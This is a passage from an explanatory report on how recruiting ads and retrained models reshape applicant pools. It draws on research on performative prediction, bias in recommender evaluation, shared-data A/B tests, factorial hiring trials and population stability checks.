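Outreach often changes a pool by changing the proportions of different groups in it. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models such shifts. Groups of people divide their time among several services and shift towards those that make smaller errors for them, while each service refits its model to its current users. An extra service that never changes can represent the option of leaving altogether.

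When there is only one employer and people can choose not to apply, a group can disappear from the applicant pool. Suppose that 70% of potential applicants have 2 years of experience and 30% have 6. The ad gives the average, 3.2 years. People whose experience differs from that figure by more than two years don't apply, so the 6-year group drops out and the next ad gives 2 years. The average error falls from 1.68 years to zero because the group that the ad described worst no longer applies.

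Dean and colleagues found better outcomes with several services. As long as every group and every service acts to reduce its own error, the total error never rises between rounds. In almost all stable outcomes, each group uses a single service. A group can remain split among several services only if all of them are equally good and ideal for that group, and a slight change would upset the balance. In a simulation with California census data, six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population, ended up divided among three services that predicted commuting times. In another simulation, adding services lowered the total error, but some groups fared worse.

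If employers' pools became segmented in this way, each employer's tests would show small errors, but only on its own applicants.

But the model fits job seekers less well than it fits users of a music service, who want accurate predictions of their taste. Applicants want the job, so those whom the ranker overrates have reason to apply again, and those it underrates have reason to leave. The pool would then fill with people who do worse than predicted, and the total error could rise. Dean and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that people move towards more accurate predictions.

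### Outside change and stable signals

Pools also change for reasons unrelated to a company's models. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round *t* as a mixture:

*D*ₜ(*θ*) = (1 − *α*ₜ) *D*(*θ*) + *α*ₜ *P*ₜ,

where *P*ₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect and *α*ₜ is its share. The outside share weakens the feedback, so the limit on sensitivity rises from *γ*/*β* to *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*), where *α* is the smallest outside share in any round.

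In the experience example with a multiplier of 1, the average rose without limit. If half the applicants came from a job centre, never saw the ad and averaged 2 years, the next average would be 2 plus 0.5 times the quoted figure, and the average would settle at 4 years. With a fifth from the job centre, it would settle at 10.

However, the stable point now moves whenever the outside world does. If a rival's layoffs raised the average at the job centre from 2 years to 4, the whole pool's average would first rise from 4 years to 5, then to 6 as later ads quoted the higher figures. Lee and Zrnic show that how well retraining works depends on how far the stable point moves over time, so retraining on the latest data works well when outside change is slow and badly when it is erratic.

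*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when a model's influence is strong. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for people with given features is a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus *β* times the model's prediction. Here *β* is the strength of the feedback, not smoothness. The experience example is a simple case with a stable signal of 2 and a *β* of 0.5. Plain retraining converges only if *β* is between −1 and 1. If the company adds a penalty *δ* on large predictions, retraining converges as long as the size of *β* is below 1 + *δ*, so a large enough penalty makes it converge for any *β*.

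The drawback is lower accuracy. With a multiplier of 1 and a penalty of 1, the company would quote half of each observed average. The quoted figure would settle at 2 years and the pool's average at 4, so the ad would remain wrong by 2 years.

For a ranker this may not matter, because only the order of the scores counts. When the feedback is equally strong for everyone, the final scores are proportional to the stable signal and keep its order. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, and retraining eventually settles on quality.

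The order can change if feedback differs between people. Suppose supervisors give better shifts to recruits with high scores, and that without this effect 30% of trained sorters and 20% of untrained ones would stay. If each percentage point of predicted retention adds 0.2 points to actual retention in both groups, the scores settle at 37.5% for trained sorters and 25% for untrained ones. If it instead adds 0.6 points for untrained sorters, because they benefit more from good shifts, their score settles at 50% and the ranker puts them first. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, in which case the stable scores need not follow the original signal.

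He applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on their own output. If 10% of each round's training data is fresh human text, 90% of the model's remaining error survives each round, and less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds. If the developer also keeps all the old generated text, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold each time the remaining error is halved. An employer would need a comparable supply of applicants whom its models had not influenced, and it would have none if every applicant had read an AI-written ad.

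### A trial that agrees with the model

A company would normally try a new ad in a few districts before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned from such a sample when both the sample and the wider population react to a model. In the worst case, which they call an "empirical echo chamber", the prediction causes people in the sample to behave as predicted, while people in the population do the opposite. For example, a trial ad that promises flexible shifts might attract exactly the people the ranker expects to stay, but attract others once rivals have copied the promise.

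Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much worse a model can do on the population than on the sample. These limits rise as more of the sample changes in response to the model's predictions, so a model that changes more of the people it learns from can learn less from them about everyone else.

The researchers illustrate this with German labour records on 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. The researchers could guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by no more than about 0.3. That guarantee is weak, since guessing 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. Almost all of the 0.3 comes from the 3% who changed, and the true gap could be much smaller. The records contain no past predictions, so nobody knows whether predictions caused those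 changes.

If the company doesn't know how people respond, the original model, fitted before anyone had reacted to it, has the tightest guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues make a case for retraining, but their company collects new data from everyone its model affects, whereas Rodemann and colleagues' company keeps retraining on one sample. The parcel company is somewhere in between, since it gets new applicants every round, but only those its ads attract.

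### Does outreach fit the assumptions?

The convergence theorems assume that people's responses change smoothly with the model's parameters, but applicants respond only to the text they read. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by making the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. An equivalent for outreach would need a measure of distance between texts under which similar ads attract similar people. Field experiments suggest that a simple measure is unlikely to work. Adding a colon and two letters to German job titles raised women's applications for business jobs by nearly half, while changing the tone of many American postings had almost no effect.

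Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. On the Spanish-language job board, gender-neutral wording raised women's share of applicants only when few neighbouring ads had it, so the same ad can attract different pools at different times. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on the history of past models. In return, they give a weaker guarantee, that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better over the whole record than the sequence the company used.

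A company can retrain its model without knowing the distribution map, but it needs the map to find the best ad. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a company could train a nearly optimal model in simulation if it knew the map well enough. No employer can simulate its applicants that well, and testing one ad takes a hiring round plus 90 days.

A company can sometimes measure how a model's predictions affect outcomes without running new experiments. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that this is possible if the company has stored the predictions and, for example, they included some randomness. Otherwise the features fully determine the score, and the company can't separate their effects. The method assumes that predictions do not change the mix of people, but outreach is meant to change it. The method could therefore help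 show whether a recruit's score affects retention, but not whom an ad attracted.

Hardt's theorem allows the mix of recorded features to change freely only if every kind of person keeps appearing in the data. An ad that drives one kind away entirely breaks that condition. An ad that attracts people with different hidden traits changes the outcomes themselves, and the theorem covers this only if the change follows Hardt's formula.

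Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive rounds. In the experience example, the average rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5 years, so the increases are 1 and 0.5. Their ratio, 0.5, is the multiplier, and the company can use it to predict that the average will settle at 4. Hardt points out that this fails if the environment is changing too. If layoffs at a rival added half a year to the third average, the company would see 2, 3 and 4 and calculate a multiplier of 1. It would conclude that the average would rise by a year in every round, although the feedback was no stronger than before.

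## What do recommender systems show about measuring inside a loop?

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, songs or posts to show each person. The company that runs it records what people click on or buy, then uses those records to train and test the next version. Recommenders repeat this loop often, so researchers know more about it than about similar loops in hiring. But much of the evidence still comes from simulations and stored records, because few outsiders can experiment on a real platform.

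### Testing on the old system's records

An offline test evaluates a recommender on stored records instead of live users. A common version hides one item from a person's history, runs the new recommender on the rest, and counts a success if the hidden item is among its suggestions. But people mostly click on what they see, and the old recommender determined what they saw. A new recommender can therefore score well by making suggestions similar to the old one's.

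An early demonstration comes from Viadeo, a French professional network whose users could list skills on their profiles. In *Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm*, De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2015) examined records from before and after two campaigns in which Viadeo suggested skills for users to add. They built two recommenders, each of which suggested a fixed set of five skills to everyone. The first suggested the skills Viadeo had promoted most, and the second suggested the most common skills that Viadeo had not promoted. Neither recommender changed, but the first one's score rose by more than 25% and the second one's fell by 33%.

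Suppose, for example, that users have listed 10,000 skills, including 2,000 mentions of the five skills the site is about to promote and 1,500 mentions of five others. If the test hides mentions at random, the recommender that suggests the first five scores 20%, and the one that suggests the other five scores 15%. The campaign then adds 1,000 mentions of the promoted skills. The scores become 27% (3,000 ÷ 11,000) and 14% (1,500 ÷ 11,000), although nobody has removed a skill from their profile.

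De Myttenaere and colleagues call this a "vicious circle", because a company that relies on such tests will tend to keep choosing systems like the one it already has. To correct for this, they weighted each skill so that it came up in the test about as often as it had before the campaigns. Adjusting 20 skills was enough to steady the score of the recommender that agreed with Viadeo. The other recommender needed more adjustments, because its score had fallen as many different skills became more common.

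Weighting worked less well for collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar people have chosen. In *Reducing offline evaluation bias of collaborative filtering algorithms* (2015), the team found that the scores of two such methods dropped sharply after the first campaign, and that weighting recovered only part of the drop. The campaigns had also changed which skills appeared together on profiles, and weights on single skills cannot correct for that.

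### A few items that decide the winner

A few heavily promoted items can determine which recommender wins an offline test. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) compared 104 versions of standard recommenders. Simpson's paradox is a pattern that holds within each group but reverses when the groups are combined. In a well-known medical example, one kidney-stone treatment had a higher success rate than another for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall success rate was lower (78% against 83%) because doctors had used it mainly for large stones, which are harder to treat.

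The old recommender system influences which items have many records, so Jadidinejad and colleagues scored the most heavily rated items separately from the rest. The table compares two methods, BPR and MF, on ratings from Yahoo!'s music service. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a method puts the songs people liked nearer the top of its list.

| Test data | BPR | MF |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary test ratings | 0.270 | 0.266 |
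| The 5 most heavily rated songs (8% of ratings) | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| The other 995 songs (92% of ratings) | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| Songs that Yahoo! picked at random | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR beats MF on the ordinary test because of five songs. The last row comes from 5,400 users whom Yahoo! had asked to rate ten randomly chosen songs, so the old recommender did not influence it. MF narrowly wins there. On the film dataset MovieLens, four films with 1% of the ratings reversed the result in the same way.

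The researchers then ranked all 104 versions by the ordinary test and again by the randomly chosen items. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.62 for the Yahoo! data and only 0.20 for a smaller dataset from a simulated coat shop. When they scored heavily rated items separately from the rest and weighted each group by its share of ratings, tau rose to 0.71 and 0.28. The corrected test is better, but on the coat data it would still be a poor guide for choosing a system.

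Jadidinejad and colleagues did not know what the old systems had shown people, so they estimated it from the number of ratings each item had. An item can also have many ratings because people like it, but the random ratings support their interpretation. Items with fewer ratings predicted the random results much better than items with many ratings.

The problem persists in newer work. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) warns that offline tests that ignore these biases can disagree with live experiments and lead a company to pick the wrong model. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) cites a survey in which 115 of 127 studies of popularity bias used offline tests without updating the model. Its own search of 347 papers found only 24 that tested a remedy over repeated retraining or on live users. It also cites simulations in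 which remedies that worked at first failed later.

### Does the loop make people's choices more alike?

Past recommendations influence later models as well as tests. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), later models tend to recommend items similar to those recommended before and to favour popular items too strongly. Over time, different groups of users may see increasingly similar items.

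Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated this process for online shopping. They trained several recommenders on the first months of real Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. For the next 24 months, each simulated shopper bought as many items per day as the real person had, but the simulation chose the items. With a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, the shopper picked from the recommender's list of 20. Otherwise the shopper picked from a mixture of generally popular items, past purchases and unfamiliar items. The researchers retrained the recommender every month on the simulated purchases.

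The Gini coefficient, the study's measure of diversity, is 0 when purchases are spread evenly across items and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. When shoppers always followed recommendations, the average coefficient for individuals was 11% to 35% lower than when they never did, so each person's purchases were more evenly spread. The coefficient for all shoppers combined was usually higher, by up to 28%, because more people bought the same popular items. NeuMF, the most accurate recommender, was an exception and left collective diversity about the same as it was without recommendations.

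A more even mixture does not necessarily mean more variety. The individual measure covers only items the person has bought, so someone who buys nothing but coffee and tea, in equal amounts, counts as perfectly diverse.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, extended the simulation to music listening on Last.fm and tracked diversity during each run. At the end of the runs, higher adoption again often went with greater individual diversity, especially for music. But at every adoption rate, individual diversity fell steadily over the 24 months. The researchers call the apparent gain "illusory".

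That conclusion seems too strong. The simulated shoppers' choices narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when they never followed a recommendation. They choose partly from their own past purchases, which could produce this narrowing without a recommender. Suppose, with invented figures, that the individual Gini coefficient rises from 0.40 to 0.60 without recommendations and from 0.30 to 0.50 with them. Choices narrow in both cases, but at each date they are more even with recommendations. The recommender's effect is the difference between the two runs on the same date. Comparing "before" with "after" would attribute all of the narrowing to the recommender, including any that would have happened without it.

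In the Amazon simulation, one recommender raised the collective coefficient from 0.71 to 0.95 as adoption went from none to full. Changes in the coefficient were much smaller for Last.fm, where the data were sparser.

In these simulations, only the starting records and the timing of purchases or listening are real. Experiments on actual platforms have had conflicting results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a randomised experiment at an online retailer by Lee and Hosanagar (2018), in which recommendations increased individual diversity and reduced collective diversity, as in the 2025 simulation. They also cite work on the music service Spotify by Anderson and colleagues (2020) and Holtz and colleagues (2020), in which recommendations reduced the diversity of individuals' listening. Whether a feedback loop makes people more alike seems to depend on the recommender, the market and the measure.

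### When two systems learn from each other

An A/B test, a live randomised comparison of two systems, avoids some problems of offline tests. But if a company keeps retraining both systems on everyone's data during the test, each learns from records the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

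In a simple version of their model, a user's result is the sum of two parts: how well the system uses its data (*b*) and how useful those data are (*d*). If the company switched everyone from the old system to the new one, the gain would be

(*b*_new − *b*_old) + (*d*_new − *d*_old).

In a test with shared data, both systems learn from the same mixture, so the second bracket disappears. The test therefore measures how well each system uses data, but not how well it produces useful data.

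Suppose the old system recommends safe favourites, and the new one also recommends some unfamiliar items, which gets fewer clicks now but produces more informative records. Per 100 recommendations, *b* is 10 clicks for the old system and 9 for the new one, while *d* is 2 for data from the old system and 4 for data from the new one. The table shows the results of several test designs, assuming equal groups.

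| Design | Old system | New system | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system alone, for all users (the truth) | 12 | 13 | +1 |
| Shared data | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| Cluster-randomised, with 90% of influence inside clusters | 12.1 | 12.9 | +0.8 |
| Data-diverted | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| User-corpus co-diverted | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With shared data, the company would reject the better system. The other three designs reduce the error in different ways:

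- A cluster-randomised test assigns whole groups of similar users to one system, so that most of the data that influence a person's recommendations come from people with the same system. This works only if the groups really are separate, and it gives less precise estimates than assigning users one by one.
- A data-diverted test assigns individuals but trains each system only on its own users. Each system then has less data, and one may suffer more from this than the other, especially if its group is smaller. In the example, halving the data costs the new system 2 clicks and the old one 1, which hides the new system's advantage.
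- A user-corpus co-diverted test also splits the items, so each group of users sees only half the catalogue. That blocks more of the influence between systems but makes both work with fewer items. The example assumes that this costs each of them one click.

These figures do not rank the designs. Brennan and colleagues also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In their main comparison, the co-diverted design reduced the bias most and clustering reduced it least, but clustering did not add a new error from having too little data. In the worst cases with shared data, the test overstated how often people accepted a system's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten.

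Their field evidence comes from a platform with millions of users that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the countries without the promotion, people whose viewing resembled that of the promoted countries also began to watch more recent content, as one would expect if records from promoted countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere. In the promoted countries, similarity to other promoted countries made almost no difference, so the influence seems to have gone mainly one way. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is not fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might have followed the same trends anyway, and the study did not randomly vary how similar countries were.

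Other remedies keep some of the shared data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting each record by how likely each system was to produce it. The company must estimate those probabilities, which Brennan and colleagues say may be difficult. In online advertising auctions, only the winning bid produces a record, so two bidding models that disagree produce different training data. *BAFF* (2026) describes a choice there between shared records, which are plentiful but biased, and separate records, which are unbiased but scarce.

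### When a shared test still picks the right winner

A company may need to know only which system to use, not exactly how much better it is. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied when a test with shared data leads to the right choice. They used a bandit model, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown quality and learns from each result.

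Their example is a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns from customers' ratings. Suppose there are two companies, one that satisfies 80% of its customers and one that satisfies 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the better average. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company disappoints its first customer and the bad one pleases its first. The good company's average is then 0 and the bad one's stays above 0, so the algorithm never tries the good company again. Because the algorithm can get stuck, its expected loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of customers.

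If the greedy algorithm runs alongside one that sometimes tries other options, it also receives the ratings from those trials. Li, Wang and Wang proved that the greedy algorithm's total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test lasts. The other algorithm still bears the losses from the trials, so the greedy one appears better, although it would do worse if the company used it for everyone.

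The test still identifies the worse algorithm when that algorithm is worse because it explores too much, since it would waste recommendations with or without the other algorithm's data. The proofs cover several standard algorithms in a simplified setting where the quality of each option never changes. For other algorithms, the general rule is plausible but not proved.

A company may not know whether an algorithm explores too little or too much. Li, Wang and Wang suggest watching what happens as more users move to the apparent winner. If the average result for all users gets worse, the winner may have depended on the other algorithm's exploration. The average could also get worse because demand fell for some other reason during the same weeks.

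A switchback experiment, which alternates the two systems over time, avoids simultaneous sharing but has similar trouble with changes in demand. Effects can also carry over between periods, for example if a customer buys something the previous system recommended.

### What carries over to outreach

The lesson about offline tests applies to hiring. Because of selective labels, the parcel company cannot tell from its records whether a new ranker finds good applicants whom the old process rejected. The same problem would arise if the company judged an AI ad writer by how closely its drafts resembled ads that had worked before. A writer that imitated the old ads would score higher than one that could reach different people.

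The Viadeo campaigns also show that a platform can change the features a ranker relies on. If a site prompts people to add "teamwork" to their profiles, more profiles will list it without anyone becoming better at teamwork. An employer that searched by listed skills would then find a different set of candidates.

Symbiosis bias could occur if the parcel company tried a new ad in half its districts while refitting one ranker on hires from all of them. The ranker used in the old-ad districts would learn partly from people the new ad attracted, so the trial would not show how either ad performs with a ranker trained on its own recruits. This bias is separate from the effect of readers comparing one employer's ads with another's.

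Assigning the ads by district would not solve this. Clustering helps a music service because a listener's recommendations depend mostly on similar listeners. A simple hiring ranker may apply one formula to everyone, so each new hire can affect the scores in every district. The company could fit a separate ranker for each half, but with forty hires, each ranker would have only twenty records. If 70% of those twenty stayed, the standard error of that rate would be about 10 percentage points, compared with about 7 for all forty.

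If the employer in *Hiring as Exploration* ran its two models for choosing interviewees side by side and trained both on everyone's interview results, it would face the problem that Li, Wang and Wang describe. The supervised model would learn from the unusual candidates the exploring model chose, without using any of its own interviews on them, so it might look better than it would alone.

Slow outcomes make this kind of bias less likely in hiring. If a trial lasts less than 90 days, no retention records from it can reach either ranker before it ends. The risk is greater when a system learns from quick responses, such as clicks on an ad, replies to a message or a recruiter's feedback on suggested candidates. Slow outcomes also mean fewer rounds of retraining. The 24 rounds in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations would take about six years if each round waited 90 days for results. For an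 employer retraining this slowly, changes in the job market over those years may matter more than whether retraining would eventually settle, which is the question performative prediction addresses.

A larger difference is that recommenders choose among items, while outreach depends on people deciding to enter the pool. Yahoo! could ask users to rate random songs because the songs were already in its catalogue. An employer can interview some applicants at random, but it cannot observe the work of people who never applied. It can, however, randomise which message people receive, as the South African lender did. Candidate sourcing is closer to a recommender, because the hiring team chooses from a list of profiles and can record whom it contacted and whom it passed over.

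The findings on diversity transfer least well to hiring. A shopper may buy hundreds of things, but people in the pymetrics study sent little more than one application each on average. Millions of people can buy the same brand of coffee, but a candidate who takes a job usually leaves the market for a while, which limits how far employers can concentrate on the same few people. The closest observation in hiring comes from Wiles and Horton's experiment, where applicant pools overlapped slightly more, but this followed the introduction of a drafting tool, not repeated retraining.

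## How can the effect of outreach be separated from the effect of the model?

Suppose the parcel company switches to an AI-written ad and a new screener in the same month, and the screener's precision falls. The company can't tell from its records alone which change was responsible. To find out, it has to choose the ad and the screener at random, independently of each other. Statisticians call this a factorial design.

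### Two ads and two screeners

The company randomly picks half its districts to run the new ad. As each application arrives, a computer picks the old or the new screener at random, whichever ad the applicant answered. Recruiters who know neither the ad nor the screener interview everyone who passes and decide who is qualified. With invented figures, precision is as follows:

| | Old ad | New ad | Effect of the ad |
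|---|---|---|---|
| Old screener | 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| New screener | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Effect of the screener | +0.05 | +0.05 | |

A company that changed the ad and the screener at once would see only a fall from 0.50 to 0.46. That fall of 0.04 combines a gain of 0.05 from the screener with a loss of 0.09 from the ad. The company might return to the old screener, although the new one is better by 0.05 on either pool.

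As in the earlier precision example, both screeners are less precise under the new ad because a smaller share of its applicants are qualified. Both screeners pass 80% of qualified applicants, but the new screener is more precise because it passes 16.4% of unqualified applicants instead of 20%.

The effects of the ad and the screener may not simply add together. If the company had fitted the new screener to people who answered the new ad, it might beat the old screener by 0.08 on that pool but by only 0.01 on the pool from the old ad. The new screener's advantage would then depend on the ad, and the company would need to test both screeners on both pools to see this.

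To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the screeners, the company would have to interview about 3,100 people who passed. The same interviews would also measure the effect of the ad, so the company wouldn't need a second trial. But to detect a 0.05 difference in the screener's advantage between the two pools, it would need about four times as many interviews. Assigning ads by district raises all these numbers, because applicants from the same district tend to be similar.

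The company should also keep both screeners unchanged during the trial or, as in a data-diverted test, refit each only on its own applicants. Whoever makes the decisions should not know which message a person received. In Karlan and Zinman's loan experiment, for example, loan officers decided whether to lend, how much and for how long without regard to the experimental interest rates, and special software revealed the final rate only afterwards. The researchers confirmed that approvals were unrelated to the hidden rates.

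### Trials that vary the message and the algorithm

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both the model and the outreach by randomising the algorithm that chose the jobs and the display of additional information. The software recommended jobs to people and did not screen people for jobs. In March 2022, invitations went to 102,314 job seekers registered with the public employment service in the French region of Auvergne–Rhône–Alpes. A second experiment in June 2023 sent 150,000 invitations. Only about a fifth of the people invited each time clicked the consent link, so the results describe that fifth.

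The 2023 experiment shows how an algorithm can change the pool by itself. One group received recommendations from the score the employment service already used. That score left 15.4% of job seekers with no recommended job and 49% with fewer than the planned ten. The researchers could not compare it with the other algorithms across the whole sample, because many people had dropped out of the comparison. They instead used a simplified version that always recommends ten jobs.

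### Trials that isolate one stage

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), previously titled *Better Together*, reports two experiments that begin after people have applied. The experiments ran on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the researchers work.

In one experiment, 1,108 of 4,323 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. Recruiters for one group saw only résumés and a résumé score, while recruiters for the other also saw a report on the AI interview. Hiring managers who didn't know about the groups interviewed everyone on the shortlists. They passed 46% of the candidates recruiters had chosen with the report and 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

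In the second experiment, the researchers randomised 34,493 applicants for one junior job as they applied. About 25,500 had to do the AI interview first, and the rest went through the usual process. Each group produced 35 finalists. Of those who had done the AI interview, 54% passed, compared with 34% of the others. This 20-point difference has a standard error of 11.8 points, so it could be due to chance. It also mixes two effects, because the interview changed both who stayed in the pool and what recruiters knew about them.

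The second result is 2.5 points higher than the first, but this difference can't be reliably attributed to the changed pool. Its standard error is about 14.5 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from −26 to +31, and the two experiments covered different jobs. Aka and colleagues conclude that they can't separate the two effects. A third group could have separated them, made up of applicants who had to complete the AI interview but whose reports the recruiters never saw. Comparing that group with the usual process would give the effect of the changed pool, and comparing it with the full AI process would give the effect of the information.

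The second experiment provides good evidence that a hiring step can select on traits that aren't recorded. Résumé score, experience, education and other recorded features together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 21.1% of the people who had completed the AI interview and failed it listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16.0% of those who had never completed it. Neither group got any further with this employer, so the gap suggests that the people who completed the interview were looking harder for work. However, asking applicants for 40 minutes of their time filters them much more strongly than changing the wording of a message.

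*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) also studied an interview requirement. According to Aka and colleagues, the trial randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for American tech jobs to a recorded interview assessed by AI, a live online interview or no interview. Requiring the AI-assessed interview cut the number who continued by about 53%, and the losses were concentrated among women and the most qualified applicants. AI and professional recruiters also rated the same recorded answers, which shows how the evaluators differ when the pool is the same.

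With separate estimates for each stage, researchers can draw conclusions about combinations that nobody has tried. In the earlier trial of a web development job, Avery and colleagues measured applicants' responses and evaluators' ratings separately. This let them calculate that an AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI.

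### A trial that starts with the ad

Mariana Oseguera of Georgetown University has designed a trial that follows more of the chain. According to AEA RCT Registry's *From Degrees to Skills* (2025), she worked with a firm hiring for entry-level jobs in software engineering, sales, administration and marketing. Each job seeker saw one of three versions of an ad at random: one that required a bachelor's degree, one that did not mention degrees, or one that stressed skills over formal education. The plan was to email about 10,000 people from the lists of the job site ZipRecruiter and to include visitors from job boards.

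In the next stage, about 500 recruiters each rate 10 to 15 candidates under one of three arrangements:

- Recruiters see an ad together with the applicants it attracted, as they would in ordinary hiring.
- Recruiters see a fixed set of applicants with a randomly chosen ad. Any difference in ratings comes from the ad's effect on the recruiter.
- Recruiters see an ad and a set of applicants, each chosen at random.

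Comparing these arrangements should show how much of a change in ratings comes from who applied and how much from the ad's influence on the people judging them. For example, recruiters might rate the same applicant without a degree lower when the job ad requires one.

Recruiters in the trial rate candidates drawn from everyone the researcher contacted, including those who did not apply, so Oseguera can test whether the people without degrees whom the ad put off were qualified. The firm's existing résumé screener scores applicants as usual, and the study records the scores.

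The trial has no published results. The ad stage ran from November 2025 to March 2026, and the registration, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists no findings. *Roofing Jobs*, Oseguera's project page at J-PAL, also describes the findings as still to come. According to the AEA RCT Registry's record of changes, she added the recruiter stage in June 2026, after the ad stage had ended, so readers can be less sure that she planned it without knowing the first stage's results.

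The trial may also be small for its purpose. If 10% of the people emailed apply, as Oseguera assumed when planning the trial, each ad would bring in only about 330 applicants, plus those from job boards.

### Detecting a changed pool

A company that can't run a factorial trial can at least check whether its pool has changed, as lenders have long done. *Monitoring your new account acquisition decisions* (Michel, 2009), a note for the credit bureau Experian, lists new marketing strategies first among the reasons a lender's applicant pool may change.

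The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). If *q* is the share of people in a score band when the company built its model and *P* is the share now, the index adds up

(*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the earlier ad that drew mostly middling applicants, the shares moved from 40%, 30% and 30% to 10%, 80% and 10%:

- low band: (0.10 − 0.40) × ln(0.10/0.40) = 0.416
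- middle band: (0.80 − 0.30) × ln(0.80/0.30) = 0.490
- top band: (0.10 − 0.30) × ln(0.10/0.30) = 0.220

The total is about 1.13. By a common rule of thumb, discussed in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. A company that tracked only the average score would have missed this change, because the average predicted chance of staying is 31% under both ads.

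The rule of thumb does not account for the number of applicants or the number of bands. With 100 applicants in ten bands, chance alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants, even an index of 0.01 would be strong evidence of a real change, though perhaps not an important one. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the pools.

In large samples, ordinary significance tests flag even very small shifts. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 customers, a test rejects stability when the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. They propose a measure that a hiring manager can understand without knowing statistics, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two distributions' shares in each band. In the example it is 10% + 30% + 10%, or 50%, so half of the distribution still matches.

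Neither measure detects selection on unobserved traits. For the earlier ad that drew stopgap applicants, the index is 0 and the overlap is 100%, even though that ad led to fewer good hires. Du Pisanie and colleagues make the same point about lending, where customers' recorded features may look stable while the agent who makes the sales call affects their outcomes. A letter or an ad could have the same effect.

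### Reweighting the records

If the mix of recorded features has changed, the company can correct for it by importance weighting. It gives each person in the new pool a weight equal to the old share of their band divided by the new share:

- low band: 0.40/0.10 = 4
- middle band: 0.30/0.80 = 0.375
- top band: 0.30/0.10 = 3

The weighted pool has the same mix as the old one. If the company knew everyone's outcome, the ranker's AUC on the weighted pool would rise from 0.61 back to 0.76, so the company could conclude that the change in mix caused the whole fall.

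The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a few people now have large weights. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 1,000 applicants it is 1,000² ÷ 2,612.5, or about 383, so the weighted estimate is roughly as uncertain as an unweighted one from 383 people. If the new ad had attracted nobody from the low band, no weighting could have corrected for their absence.

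For the stopgap ad, all the weights are 1, so weighting changes nothing.

Reweighting may achieve little on real data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used records from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, so the researchers could compare estimates from ordinary records with results from a random sample. When they tested a model only on borrowers Monedo had accepted in the usual way, the estimated AUC was off by about 0.12. Reweighting those borrowers to resemble all applicants left it off by about 0.13. Reweighting did better on some other measures, such as the share of bad loans among the applicants with the best scores.

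A different method adds the rejected applicants to the test set, randomly assigns them good or bad outcomes based on an existing score, and averages the results over many repetitions. It reduced the error in AUC to about 0.01. The method works only if the company has kept its rejected applicants' records. In simulations, it was less accurate when staff had overruled the model for reasons missing from the data, but it still did better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

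### Splitting a change in error into two parts

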